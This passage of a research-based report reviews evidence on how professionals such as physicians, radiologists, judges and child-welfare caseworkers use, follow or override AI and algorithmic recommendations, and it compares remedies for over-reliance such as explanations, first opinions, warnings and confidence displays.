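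### Better decisions with AI

A later trial found a large gain in open-ended diagnosis. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports that 58 physicians in Pakistan, all trained to use language models, scored 71.4% with a model and 42.6% with conventional resources alone. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, physicians who were given wrong advice in half the cases still scored 73.3%. This hints that advice that is wrong half the time is better than none, but the two trials may have used different cases, which may not have been equally hard.

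Physicians will also change decisions they have already made. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 50 US physicians to watch a video of a patient with chest pain, played by either a white man or a Black woman. After answering each of four multiple-choice questions, the physicians got help from GPT-4 and could revise their answer. Their scores rose from 47% to 65% for the man and from 63% to 80% for the woman. Every physician received AI help, so we cannot tell from this study how much they would have improved by thinking again without it.

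Much of the gain came from one question. Only 12% of physicians initially chose the correct answer, aspirin and referral to the emergency department, while 62% chose aspirin and an urgent stress test within two or three days. GPT-4's stored response was correct, but when the researchers repeated the question in May 2024, ChatGPT sometimes recommended the stress test. That advice would have reinforced the mistake most physicians had made. Their willingness to revise their answers helped here because the advice was right, but it would lead to commission errors if the advice were wrong.

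The strongest evidence of benefit comes from breast screening. The Swedish MASAI trial, whose full results appeared in January 2026, randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the main results.

| Result | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
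| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Cancers that appear between screenings are the best available check on omission errors, because many cancers missed at one screening show up before the next. The rate of these cancers was 12% lower with AI, and the data rule out an increase of more than about 18%. Any new omission errors were therefore too few to outweigh the cancers the AI helped to find.

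The gain in sensitivity is harder to interpret. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared before the next screening. Most of the extra cancers might have been found at a later screening or never have caused harm. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary diagnoses.

MASAI also tested more than the influence of marks on readers. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the software also assigned each image to one or two radiologists, which helped to cut the reading workload by 44%. A Korean study is closer to one person working with one system. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that single readers in that study found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.01 without it. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports similar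 results from routine use in Germany, where detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without.

In their 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to fall short of the AI when the AI was better than the person, and to outperform both when the person was better.

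The experiments in the meta-analysis predate today's models, but newer results fit the pattern. In the trial of trained physicians in Pakistan, the language model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it. In the first block of the heart-sound study, participants were right 81% of the time with an AI that was right 90% of the time. In the later blocks, participants were more accurate than the failing AI and prevented some of its errors, so these results do not establish that the AI should decide alone.

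### More accurate on average, with new errors

Average accuracy can rise while people make errors they would not have made alone. For cancers, the change in a reader's sensitivity is:

(share the AI finds × gain on those) − (share the AI misses × loss on those)

In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, an AI missed 8 of 95 cancers, or about 8%. Suppose using the AI raises readers' sensitivity by five points on the cancers it finds and lowers it by 32 points on those it misses, as in the study by Taib and colleagues. Of every 1,000 cancers, readers would then find about 46 they would have missed alone and miss about 27 they would have found alone, so overall sensitivity would rise by about two points.

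The 27 patients whose cancers readers miss because of the AI get no benefit from the 46 extra detections in other patients, and a hospital that tracks only total detections will not learn about these misses. A trial such as MASAI measures the net result, which matters most in deciding whether to adopt a system, but it does not identify the missed cancers that a reader would have found without the AI.

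The same readers would look much worse in a test set with more AI errors. Taib and colleagues chose images on which the AI missed 14 of 40 cancers, or 35%. If readers again gained five points on the cancers the AI caught and lost 32 on those it missed, their overall sensitivity would fall by about eight points.

Researchers include many wrong outputs in their test sets because a system that errs once in a hundred cases would produce only about ten errors in 1,000 cases. But because researchers choose the proportion of wrong outputs, multiplying it by the rate at which people err on those cases gives a figure that is meaningless for practice. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, and inexperienced radiologists gave a wrong rating for about 80% of those images, which is about 240 wrong ratings per 1,000 images. If only 3% of suggestions were wrong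 and the radiologists behaved in the same way, there would be about 24.

Professionals may respond differently to AI errors in an experiment than at work. Frequent errors can put people on guard, so an experiment may underestimate how often they would follow a rare one. But a radiologist in an experiment has no patient to harm and may take less care than usual. Researchers also tend to pick difficult images, on which people have more reason to defer. Because these effects can bias the result in either direction, an organisation cannot simply scale an experimental figure down to its own error rate. It would need to know how often its system is wrong and how often its own staff catch the errors under normal working conditions.

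## When professionals override the system, and for whom

Court and child-protection records show that professionals override many of the recommendations they receive in ordinary work, where a wrong decision affects a real person, and that they do so more often for some groups than for others. The strongest field studies cover old tools. The court systems described here, which judges used between 2001 and 2020, were checklists that added up points for things such as age and previous convictions. Today's tools are far more capable, but the judge's position has changed less. A judge still has a score, a file and a few minutes to decide, and personally signs the decision.

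### How far recommendations move judges

In July 2002, courts across Virginia began using a risk score when sentencing people for drug, theft and fraud offences. The state wanted to keep the lowest-risk quarter of these offenders out of jail and prison. A probation officer or prosecutor added up the points on a worksheet. If the total was below the cut-off, a ticked box on the cover sheet recommended an alternative punishment, but judges could ignore the recommendation.

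In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared offenders just below the cut-off with those just above it. The two groups had similar ages, records and guideline sentences, so a sudden difference in punishment at the cut-off is probably due to the recommendation. Offenders who just qualified for the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

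Judges followed only 44% of the recommendations for an alternative punishment. One Virginia judge remarked, "I also don't go to psychics". The jump at the cut-off is a better measure of influence than this agreement rate, although it applies only to offenders who scored near the cut-off.

To estimate the tool's overall effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared how sentences changed after its introduction for offenders who were eligible for a score and those who were not. The ineligible group indicates what would have changed without the tool. The incarceration rate for eligible offenders stayed the same. Since low scorers became more likely to avoid jail, high scorers must have become more likely to go there. Judges apparently treated an empty box as advice too, although the policy was meant only to reduce punishment.

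The tool also did not clearly reduce crime. In the main estimate, new felony convictions within three years rose by about one percentage point. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) again report no detectable gain in public safety in the published version.

Virginia's judges received the score and the recommendation together, so the study cannot separate their effects. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses a change in Kentucky's bail law to separate them, analysing about 131,000 bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. At first, a court officer could tell the judge over the phone whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law added a recommendation to release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. The risk calculation stayed the same, and judges could depart from the recommendation by giving a reason as short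 as "flight risk".

High-risk defendants got no new recommendation, so they serve as the comparison group. The share of other defendants who received bail without a money requirement rose by 15 percentage points relative to that group, from a starting level of 31%.

Some of this rise may have come from the risk level itself, because the law also required judges to consider it. Albright estimated how often they already did so by looking at the border between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The label made a difference of 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 points after it. If judges responded to the label the same way in both periods, they were already using it in about 80% of cases before the law (7.9 / 9.9). After adjusting for the other 20%, the recommendation alone raised the rate of lenient bail by 4.6 to 6.2 points for defendants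 near the high-risk cut-off. Only 16% of those just above the cut-off got lenient bail, so this is a relative increase of 30% to 40%.

### Cover for a lenient decision

The recommendation gave Kentucky's judges almost no new information about the defendant, but Albright suggests that it changed how much blame a judge would face for a mistake. If a released defendant commits a crime, the public may blame the judge, but the judge can point to the state's recommendation. Unnecessary detention rarely attracts the same blame, because nobody finds out how the detained person would have behaved.

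In Albright's model, a judge requires money when:

chance of detention × cost of detaining < chance of misconduct × blame for misconduct

Suppose that requiring money bail leads to detention half the time and that the judge counts detaining someone as a loss of 4 units. The expected loss from requiring money is then 2 units. If the defendant has a 20% chance of misconduct after release and the judge would receive 15 units of blame for it, the expected blame from release is 3 units, so the judge requires money. If a recommendation to release reduces the blame to 8 units, the expected blame falls to 1.6 units and the judge releases the defendant, even though the risk of misconduct hasn't changed.

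Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders, introduced in 2001, fits this explanation. It could only raise the upper limit of the recommended sentence, yet afterwards people convicted of rape were 5 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 24% shorter. Several judges told Stevenson and Doleac that a low score gave them a second opinion to point to if they were lenient.

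Neither study measured blame, so the evidence about it is indirect. Kentucky's judges may simply have thought they should do what the legislature asked.

### Who gets the exception

Virginia's score counted heavily against young offenders. Being under 30 added 13 points, compared with nine for five or more previous adult incarcerations. Judges resisted this. Among offenders with the same score and guideline sentence, those under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely than older ones to avoid jail or prison.

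The tool still raised the incarceration rate of offenders under 23 by 4 points relative to older ones. In Stevenson and Doleac's simulation, the relative increase would have been 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. Judges prevented much of the harm to young people, but they also gave up much of the promised reduction in crime, because age is one of the best predictors of reoffending. They may have understood the risk and shown leniency anyway. Courts have long treated young people as less culpable, and a sentencing judge may weigh culpability as well as risk.

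Above the cut-off, where the tool did not recommend an alternative punishment, Black defendants were about 3 percentage points less likely to get one than white defendants with the same score and guideline sentence. Below the cut-off, the difference was not statistically significant. Stevenson and Doleac found no change in racial disparities statewide, although they could not rule out a 12% increase in Black defendants' sentences relative to white defendants'.

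In the half of courts that responded most strongly to the cut-off, Black defendants' sentences did rise, by about 17% relative to white defendants'. This was partly because Black defendants had higher scores on average, and partly because judges treated them more harshly than white defendants with the same score. This result is less certain than the statewide one, because the researchers chose the courts using noisy estimates of each judge's response. Still, it is a reason not to assume that closer adherence to a tool will make treatment more equal.

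The Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports that Kentucky's pretrial tool increased racial disparities because judges ignored lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, an apparent case of unequal treatment by individual judges. However, Stevenson and Doleac attribute the increases found in earlier pretrial studies largely to regional differences in how much courts used the tools.

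Suppose one county has 900 white and 100 Black defendants, and its judges follow 60% of lenient recommendations. Another has 500 of each, and its judges follow 30%. Every judge treats Black and white defendants alike. Across both counties, judges still follow the lenient recommendation for 49% of white defendants and only 35% of Black defendants. This disparity has real effects on defendants, but training individual judges to avoid racial bias would not remove it. An organisation would need to compare override rates within each decision-maker's caseload and across the whole service.

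A defendant's income can also change how judges respond to risk information. Palo Alto University's *The Role of Risk Assessment Instruments and Algorithms in Criminal Justice Decision-Making* describes an experiment in which 340 judges sentenced an imaginary defendant. The researchers randomly varied only whether the defendant was relatively rich or poor and whether the judge saw risk information. The risk information made incarceration less likely for the richer defendant and more likely for the poorer one. Judges may see poverty as a reason for sympathy until a risk score makes them think about what the defendant might do next.

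### Whether overrides improve decisions

Unequal overrides might be justified if they corrected the system's mistakes. Bail is a better setting for testing this than sentencing, where judges pursue several aims at once. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city, where the law directs judges to release most defendants while minimising missed court dates and new arrests, which the researchers call misconduct. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges from October 2016 to March 2020. Judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

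A lenient judge will usually see more misconduct than a strict one, whatever their skill. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared the judge's misconduct rate with the rate that would result from releasing the 80% whom the algorithm scored as least risky. A judge who was stricter than the algorithm but agreed with its ranking would match its misconduct rate, while a judge with useful extra knowledge would have a lower one.

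Nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if released. However, the court's rota assigned similar defendants to different judges more or less at random, and some judges released almost everyone below a given score. The outcomes of the defendants they released are therefore close to the average for that whole group. The researchers extended the trend across all judges to a release rate of 100% to estimate what would happen if every judge released everyone in the group.

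Misconduct was on average 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges' decisions than it would have been if the algorithm had released defendants at the same rates. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have had less misconduct if they had chosen their overrides at random. But about 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, so a person working with a tool can outperform the tool alone.

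The algorithm set a low standard. Following its recommendation to detain the riskiest 16% of defendants would reduce the estimated misconduct rate only from 14.7%, the rate if everyone were released, to 13.8%. With such a small difference, the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm depends on how well the researchers extended the trend. A different way of extending it lowers the 14.7% to 13.5%. Angelova and colleagues reach similar conclusions with several methods, but they also calculate that without the random assignment of judges, the data would be compatible with anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse. A randomised trial, such as one of pretrial scores in Dane County, Wisconsin, needs fewer assumptions.

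Allowing only the best judges to override would also be hard. The estimates are too imprecise to identify most of them individually, even with an average of about 600 cases per judge. The better judges had similar experience, political affiliations and demographic backgrounds to the others, although far fewer had worked in law enforcement. Most employers have less data on each person and do not assign cases at random.

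Angelova and colleagues cite similar, older evidence from hiring. In a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, managers who often overrode job test results ended up with worse hires. Managers can notice an applicant's charm in an interview, which the test doesn't capture, but charm may predict little about performance.

The radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues also had information the AI lacked, the patient's clinical history. It made them more accurate, whereas AI predictions alone did not on average. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and also treated them as independent of their own reading, even though both came from the same image. Treating the two as independent makes a radiologist too confident when the AI agrees. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would correct the underweighting but could make this overconfidence worse.

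### When the score itself was wrong

Child-welfare screening in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is a more favourable example of overriding. Since 2016, staff who answer calls about suspected abuse or neglect have seen a score from 1 to 20 that estimates the risk that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. They use the score, the call and the county's records to decide whether to recommend an investigation.

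For a time, a technical fault miscalculated some of the score's inputs, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares the scores workers saw with those the system should have produced. Workers' decisions changed after the county introduced the tool, so they were not ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow it when the score was wrong, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval.

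The doctors who kept deferring to a failing AI in the heart-sound experiment had only the recordings to check it against. The call workers had a caller's account and the family's history, so they could notice when a low score did not fit a serious allegation. However, the fault did not affect cases at random, and an error in a few inputs often changes a score only slightly. The study therefore gives stronger evidence that workers used other information than it does that they would catch any given error.

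Allegheny's workers also narrowed the racial gap in who was investigated. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), by Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, analysed four years of screening decisions. The tool alone would have produced a 20% disparity between Black and white children in investigation rates, and the workers' decisions reduced it to 9%. In interviews, workers said they looked at the whole situation and made allowances for the tool's limitations. The smaller disparity does not establish that individual decisions were more accurate, but the effect of discretion here contrasts with Virginia's most responsive courts, where the racial gap widened.

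### Advice that fits a belief

People may also accept an output because it agrees with what they already think. This can be reasonable, since a call worker who has heard a detailed and credible allegation has good grounds to believe a high score and doubt a low one. It becomes a bias when the belief comes from a stereotype about a group rather than from the case.

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands. In the second, with 904 participants, people were more likely to follow advice that matched a group stereotype, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call "selective adherence". The effect was similar whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert, so replacing the algorithm with an expert would not have solved the problem.

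The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants and found no selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on an algorithm that produced discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the effect may also be weaker among people who make such decisions for a living, or the earlier result may not be robust. The experiments show that selective adherence is a risk worth testing for, but not that it is common among officials.

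After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, the less accurate bail judges became much more likely to detain other defendants with low risk scores. The increase was largest for defendants who resembled people typically arrested for violent crimes. The extra detentions did not detectably reduce misconduct. In a survey, the less accurate judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race than the more accurate judges, who emphasised mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. The algorithm considered none of those three factors.

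### Telling knowledge from bias

Since both kinds of override rely on factors outside the score, an organisation needs to test whether those factors improve decisions. Angelova and colleagues tested this with a second algorithm that predicted the judges' release decisions from the recorded facts. This modelled what a judge would decide without unrecorded information or passing moods. The more accurate judges did better than the model of their decisions, so the unrecorded part of their reasoning contained useful knowledge, while the less accurate judges did worse than the model of theirs, so that part of their reasoning was mostly noise.

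This test requires outcome data, which is often missing for the people a decision affects most, such as rejected job applicants. Without it, an auditor can still check whether overrides are more common when the output is known to be wrong, as they were in Allegheny. If overrides are equally common for right and wrong outputs, professionals are not picking out the errors, even if they give a sensible reason for each override.

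Comparing people with the same score and recorded facts reveals unequal treatment, but not its cause. Suppose caseworkers override low-risk scores more often for families in one neighbourhood. They may know that a local clinic has closed, or they may distrust the residents. If the closure is the reason, the overrides should mostly involve families who depended on the clinic, and those families should need more help than their scores indicated. If distrust is the reason, the extra investigations should find no more need than investigations of families with the same score elsewhere.

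Stevenson and Doleac tried a similar check in Virginia. They built their own estimate of each offender's risk from more detailed records, then tested whether judges departed from the official score when the new estimate differed from it. They found no sign of this, which suggests that judges were not correcting errors in the score. But the new estimate also came from court records, so it could not reflect anything a judge learned only in the courtroom.

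Some professionals override a system because they have a different aim, rather than because they know more or are biased. A judge who keeps a 20-year-old out of prison may agree that the risk of reoffending is high but think a prison sentence would be unjust. Data on reoffending cannot settle whether that decision was right. The organisation has to decide which aims its staff may pursue, then check whether they show the same leniency to everyone who qualifies. In Virginia, for instance, an auditor could compare the sentences judges give to young Black and young white offenders with the same score and guideline sentence.

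## Whether explanations, warnings and a first opinion reduce over-reliance

If staff follow too many wrong outputs, an organisation can change what the screen shows or when the output appears. The aim is to make staff more selective, because a change that only makes them more sceptical will also lead them to reject correct outputs.

### Heat maps and biased models

An explanation should let the decision-maker spot an AI's bad reasoning and reject its output. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a test of this idea by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, published in *JAMA* in December 2023. In it, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed written cases of sudden breathing failure. The researchers had deliberately biased some of the AI models, including one that rated pneumonia as likely if the patient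 was 80 or older. Half the clinicians also saw a heat map of the chest X-ray areas that had influenced the model.

| Change from 73% accuracy without AI | No heat map | Heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased models, clinicians who saw heat maps did about two points better than those who did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The data are compatible with any effect from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The heat maps therefore did not fully undo the harm from the biased advice, but they may have undone a useful part of it.

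The heat maps were hard to interpret. For the model biased by age, they highlighted areas of low bone density. To detect the bias, a clinician had to notice that these areas were irrelevant to pneumonia, realise that low bone density is a sign of age, and conclude that the model was using age. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that two-thirds of participants did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics, so few would have been looking for signs of it.

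Heat maps may add little even when a model works normally. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time working alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% when a heat map was added to the prediction. The gain from the heat map was not statistically significant.

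### When checking is easier than doing the task

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an output against the benefit of being right. On this account, an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task unaided.

They tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to work out which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

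The drawn route reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, which were hard to solve alone, but made no clear difference in small and medium ones. Written directions ("left, up, right") did not help for any maze size, probably because they took so much effort to follow. When the drawn line changed colour after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it followed a wrong suggestion. Raising the bonus for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance.

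The same reasoning applies to the caseworker whose ten-minute check saved only 2.4 minutes of correction when one output in a hundred was wrong. An explanation that cut the check to two minutes, perhaps by linking to the right page of a medical letter, would make checking worthwhile again.

However, mazes are an unusually favourable test because a route through a wall is certainly wrong. Explanations at work rarely contain such clear proof of whether the AI is right. For instance, a heat map over the correct part of a lung does not establish that the patient has pneumonia.

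### Reasons in prose

Language models can explain their advice in words, so people don't have to interpret a picture. But checking a written argument can take as much work as making the decision. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people predicted incomes and reoffending with an AI's advice. Adding analyses written by a language model did not significantly change their accuracy, over-reliance or under-reliance. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on evaluating tutoring, written reasoning increased over-reliance, while highlighting parts of the text had no notable effect.

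Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) found a more favourable result in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases with scans. Some worked alone, while others saw a diagnosis from GPT-4, an older model. The diagnosis came with little or no explanation, as the first of five possibilities, or with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

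Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists catch its errors, but their figures give little support for this. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about 30% of the time when they saw the reasoning, and between 25% and 31% of the time when they saw only a diagnosis. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases against 75%), so some of the gain probably came from better advice. An analysis that adjusted for this still favoured the reasoning. Another analysis found no significant benefit, but it included only cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, which left out the cases where the format could matter most.

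The list of five diagnoses had a worse effect. Radiologists who saw it followed a wrong first suggestion 63% to 80% of the time, even though doctors often list alternatives to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five seems complete, so readers stop looking for other possibilities. However, the formats produced errors on different cases, which may account for some of the gap.

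An explanation may also make a system seem more competent than it is. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026), 200 people judged whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000, with help from an AI that was right half the time. About half the participants also saw which features of each car had influenced the AI's answer.

People who found the AI more transparent were more likely to give up a correct answer for its wrong one. The researchers used a statistical model to divide this association, +0.17 in total, into three parts. The direct part was −0.26, which suggests that understanding the AI helped people resist its errors. But people who found the AI more transparent also trusted its competence more, which contributed +0.21, and were more inclined to hold it responsible for the result, which contributed +0.22.

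These figures do not establish that explanations caused more errors. The researchers randomised who saw explanations, but not how transparent people found the AI, and they asked about transparency, trust and responsibility only after the task. Someone who had relied heavily on the AI might have rated it highly on all three. The correlation between seeing explanations and making harmful switches was only 0.11, which could easily be due to chance in a sample of this size.

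### Explanations or evidence

An organisation can also show the evidence behind an output. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims, half of which were wrong. Participants could use a verdict or say that the claim needed more research. Two source documents were one click away on the same screen. Some participants also saw an explanation of the verdict, and others an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain.

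Participants used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, and neither kind of explanation changed these rates significantly. But fewer participants opened all the documents when they had an explanation (55% and 57% in the two groups) than when they had none (83%). Reading less did no measurable harm in the experiment, but it could at work if an explanation leaves out something important.

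Even when given explanations, people opened far more documents than in earlier studies cited by Warren and colleagues, in which only 10% to 28% clicked on links to outside sources. Putting the documents on the same screen made checking easier, which fits the results from the mazes. But everyone in the experiment had access to the documents, so it cannot show how much that access reduced over-reliance.

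### A first opinion or a pause

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick decision to make the person think, such as a checklist or a pause before a diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied this idea from medicine to AI advice. In the experiment, 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of meals. Depending on the forcing function, participants had to make their own choice before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it.

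| Result | No AI | AI with simple explanations | AI with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Same ingredient as the wrong AI | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right ingredient over all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing steps more than tripled the rate of correct choices when the AI was wrong, from 8% to 27%, though people still did much worse than those without AI. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 56% to 57%, which implies that accuracy when the AI was right fell from about 72%, or (56 − 0.25 × 8) / 0.75, to about 67%, or (57 − 0.25 × 27) / 0.75.

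A 30-second wait would add half an hour to a day with 60 files, and a full first opinion could take much longer. Participants rated the forcing versions as more complex and liked and trusted them slightly less, although the differences in liking and trust were not statistically significant. Across all the versions with AI, people who liked or trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong. An organisation that lets staff pick their favourite design may therefore get the one with the most over-reliance.

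Newer results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-participant experiment on predicting violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing steps failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy demanding thought. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people who answered reflective questions about the AI's advice still tended to follow it when it was wrong. Giving a first opinion did not help the doctors and students in the heart-sound study either.

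A first opinion probably protects people from over-relying on an AI only if they have grounds to defend it. Someone who sees a bowl of rice in a photograph can tell that the AI has missed it. The heart-sound participants had only an uncertain impression of a recording, and they believed the AI was highly accurate.

Committing to an answer can also make people reject good advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to switch to the AI's answer when it differed (odds ratio 0.58), after adjusting for which answers were right. Everyone gave a first answer, so this does not show that giving one caused the resistance. However, Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but helped little afterwards.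 A recorded first opinion might still be useful as a baseline for an audit.

### General warnings and a traffic light

A general warning that AI makes mistakes does not help anyone tell which output is wrong. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their review that instructions do not prevent automation bias. Labelling political messages as AI-generated also did not make them less persuasive. Matschak and colleagues recommend warning users that an explanation may be imprecise and reminding them that the final decision is theirs, but they did not test either message.

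Warnings about particular outputs are more promising. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained to use AI. The physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained serious planted errors. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. Each rating was the recommendation's average score from three language models of different families.

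The group with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That gain seems large enough to matter, since wrong recommendations in half the cases had lowered scores by 14 points in the team's earlier trial. The published summary does not separate results for correct and wrong recommendations, so the warnings may have helped physicians reject errors, accept good advice or both. The trial also cannot separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the light.

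Qazi and colleagues call the intervention a nudge, a change in presentation that steers people without removing options. But the light also gave physicians new information, in effect a second opinion from three other models. The light can help only if those models detect the error. They may detect deliberately planted errors more easily than the errors ChatGPT makes by itself, especially if all the models tend to make the same errors. A green light on a shared error could make a physician more likely to accept it.

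### Showing the system's confidence

A system's confidence is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the outputs it marks as 70% certain are right. Suppose a system is right on 95% of one half of a set of claims and 55% of the other half, and displays those probabilities. A caseworker working alone is right on 75% of each half. If the caseworker follows the system on the first half and decides the second half alone, the combined accuracy is (95 + 75) / 2 = 85%.

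That gain depends on the caseworker being more accurate than the system on the claims it is unsure about. If the caseworker is also right on only 55% of those claims, the combined accuracy is 75%, the same as for the system alone. A low probability is then a reason to gather more information or ask a colleague, but not a reason for the caseworker to trust their own answer over the system's.

Evidence is mixed on whether people make good use of displays of an AI's confidence. *Engaging with AI* reports that showing the system's confidence helped people follow it when it was right and rely on it less when it was wrong. But Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference in results between people who were told how confident the AI was whenever it was unsure and people who saw only an explanation.

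People may also respond to certainty figures that don't help them spot errors. In the fact-checking study, participants used 63% of verdicts shown with high certainty and 47% of those shown with low certainty, even though Warren and colleagues had balanced the claims so that the AI was right equally often at both levels. Some figures were also confusing, such as the 31% certainty shown with one verdict of "false", which a reader could take to mean that the claim was probably true. The figure was based on how spread out the model's predictions were, and was not the probability that the verdict was right.

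An organisation should therefore check calibration on its own recent cases before displaying a probability. It should repeat the check, because a figure from the original validation can be badly wrong if the system later deteriorates.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Strength of evidence | Time for the decision-maker | Effect with wrong advice | Effect with correct advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
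| Heat maps | One large randomised study of clinicians, and a small study of neurosurgeons | Short | No clear protection | Small gain at most |
| Written reasons | Several experiments with mixed results | Time to read them | Little change, or more over-reliance | More use by radiologists in one study |
| Explanations that are easy to check | Good evidence from mazes, little from professional work | Can save time | Less over-reliance on hard mazes | Not measured separately |
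| First opinion or pause | Several experiments with conflicting results | From 30 seconds to a full unaided decision | Less over-reliance in one study, no benefit in others | Probably some loss |
| Traffic light from other models | One randomised trial of 72 physicians | Short | Not reported separately | Not reported separately |
| Calibrated confidence | A few experiments with mixed results | Short | Helps if errors cluster at low confidence | Some loss if people reject correct but uncertain outputs |

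A trial that reports only over-reliance can make a harmful remedy look successful. *Adjust for Trust* (2025), which tests ways to correct for too much or too little trust, measures over-reliance and under-reliance separately. With both results, an organisation can estimate the net effect for its own system by weighting the change in over-reliance by how often the system is wrong, and the change in under-reliance by how often it is right.

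In the meal experiment, the forcing steps raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 when it was right. The AI was wrong a quarter of the time, so the net effect was 0.25 × 19 − 0.75 × 5, a gain of one point. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 90% of the time, accuracy would fall by 2.6 points. The gain and loss would cancel out with an AI that was right about 79% of the time, though this figure is rough because the 5-point loss is an estimate.

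Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but some may do more harm than others. With the AI that is right 90% of the time, the forcing step would still be worthwhile, before counting staff time, if following a wrong output did more than about 2.4 times as much harm as rejecting a correct one (4.5 / 1.9). A benefits office might reasonably decide that the harm exceeds this ratio when the system recommends refusing a claim but not when it recommends an award, and so ask for a first opinion only on the claims most likely to end in refusal.

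## How repeated use changes skill and later judgement

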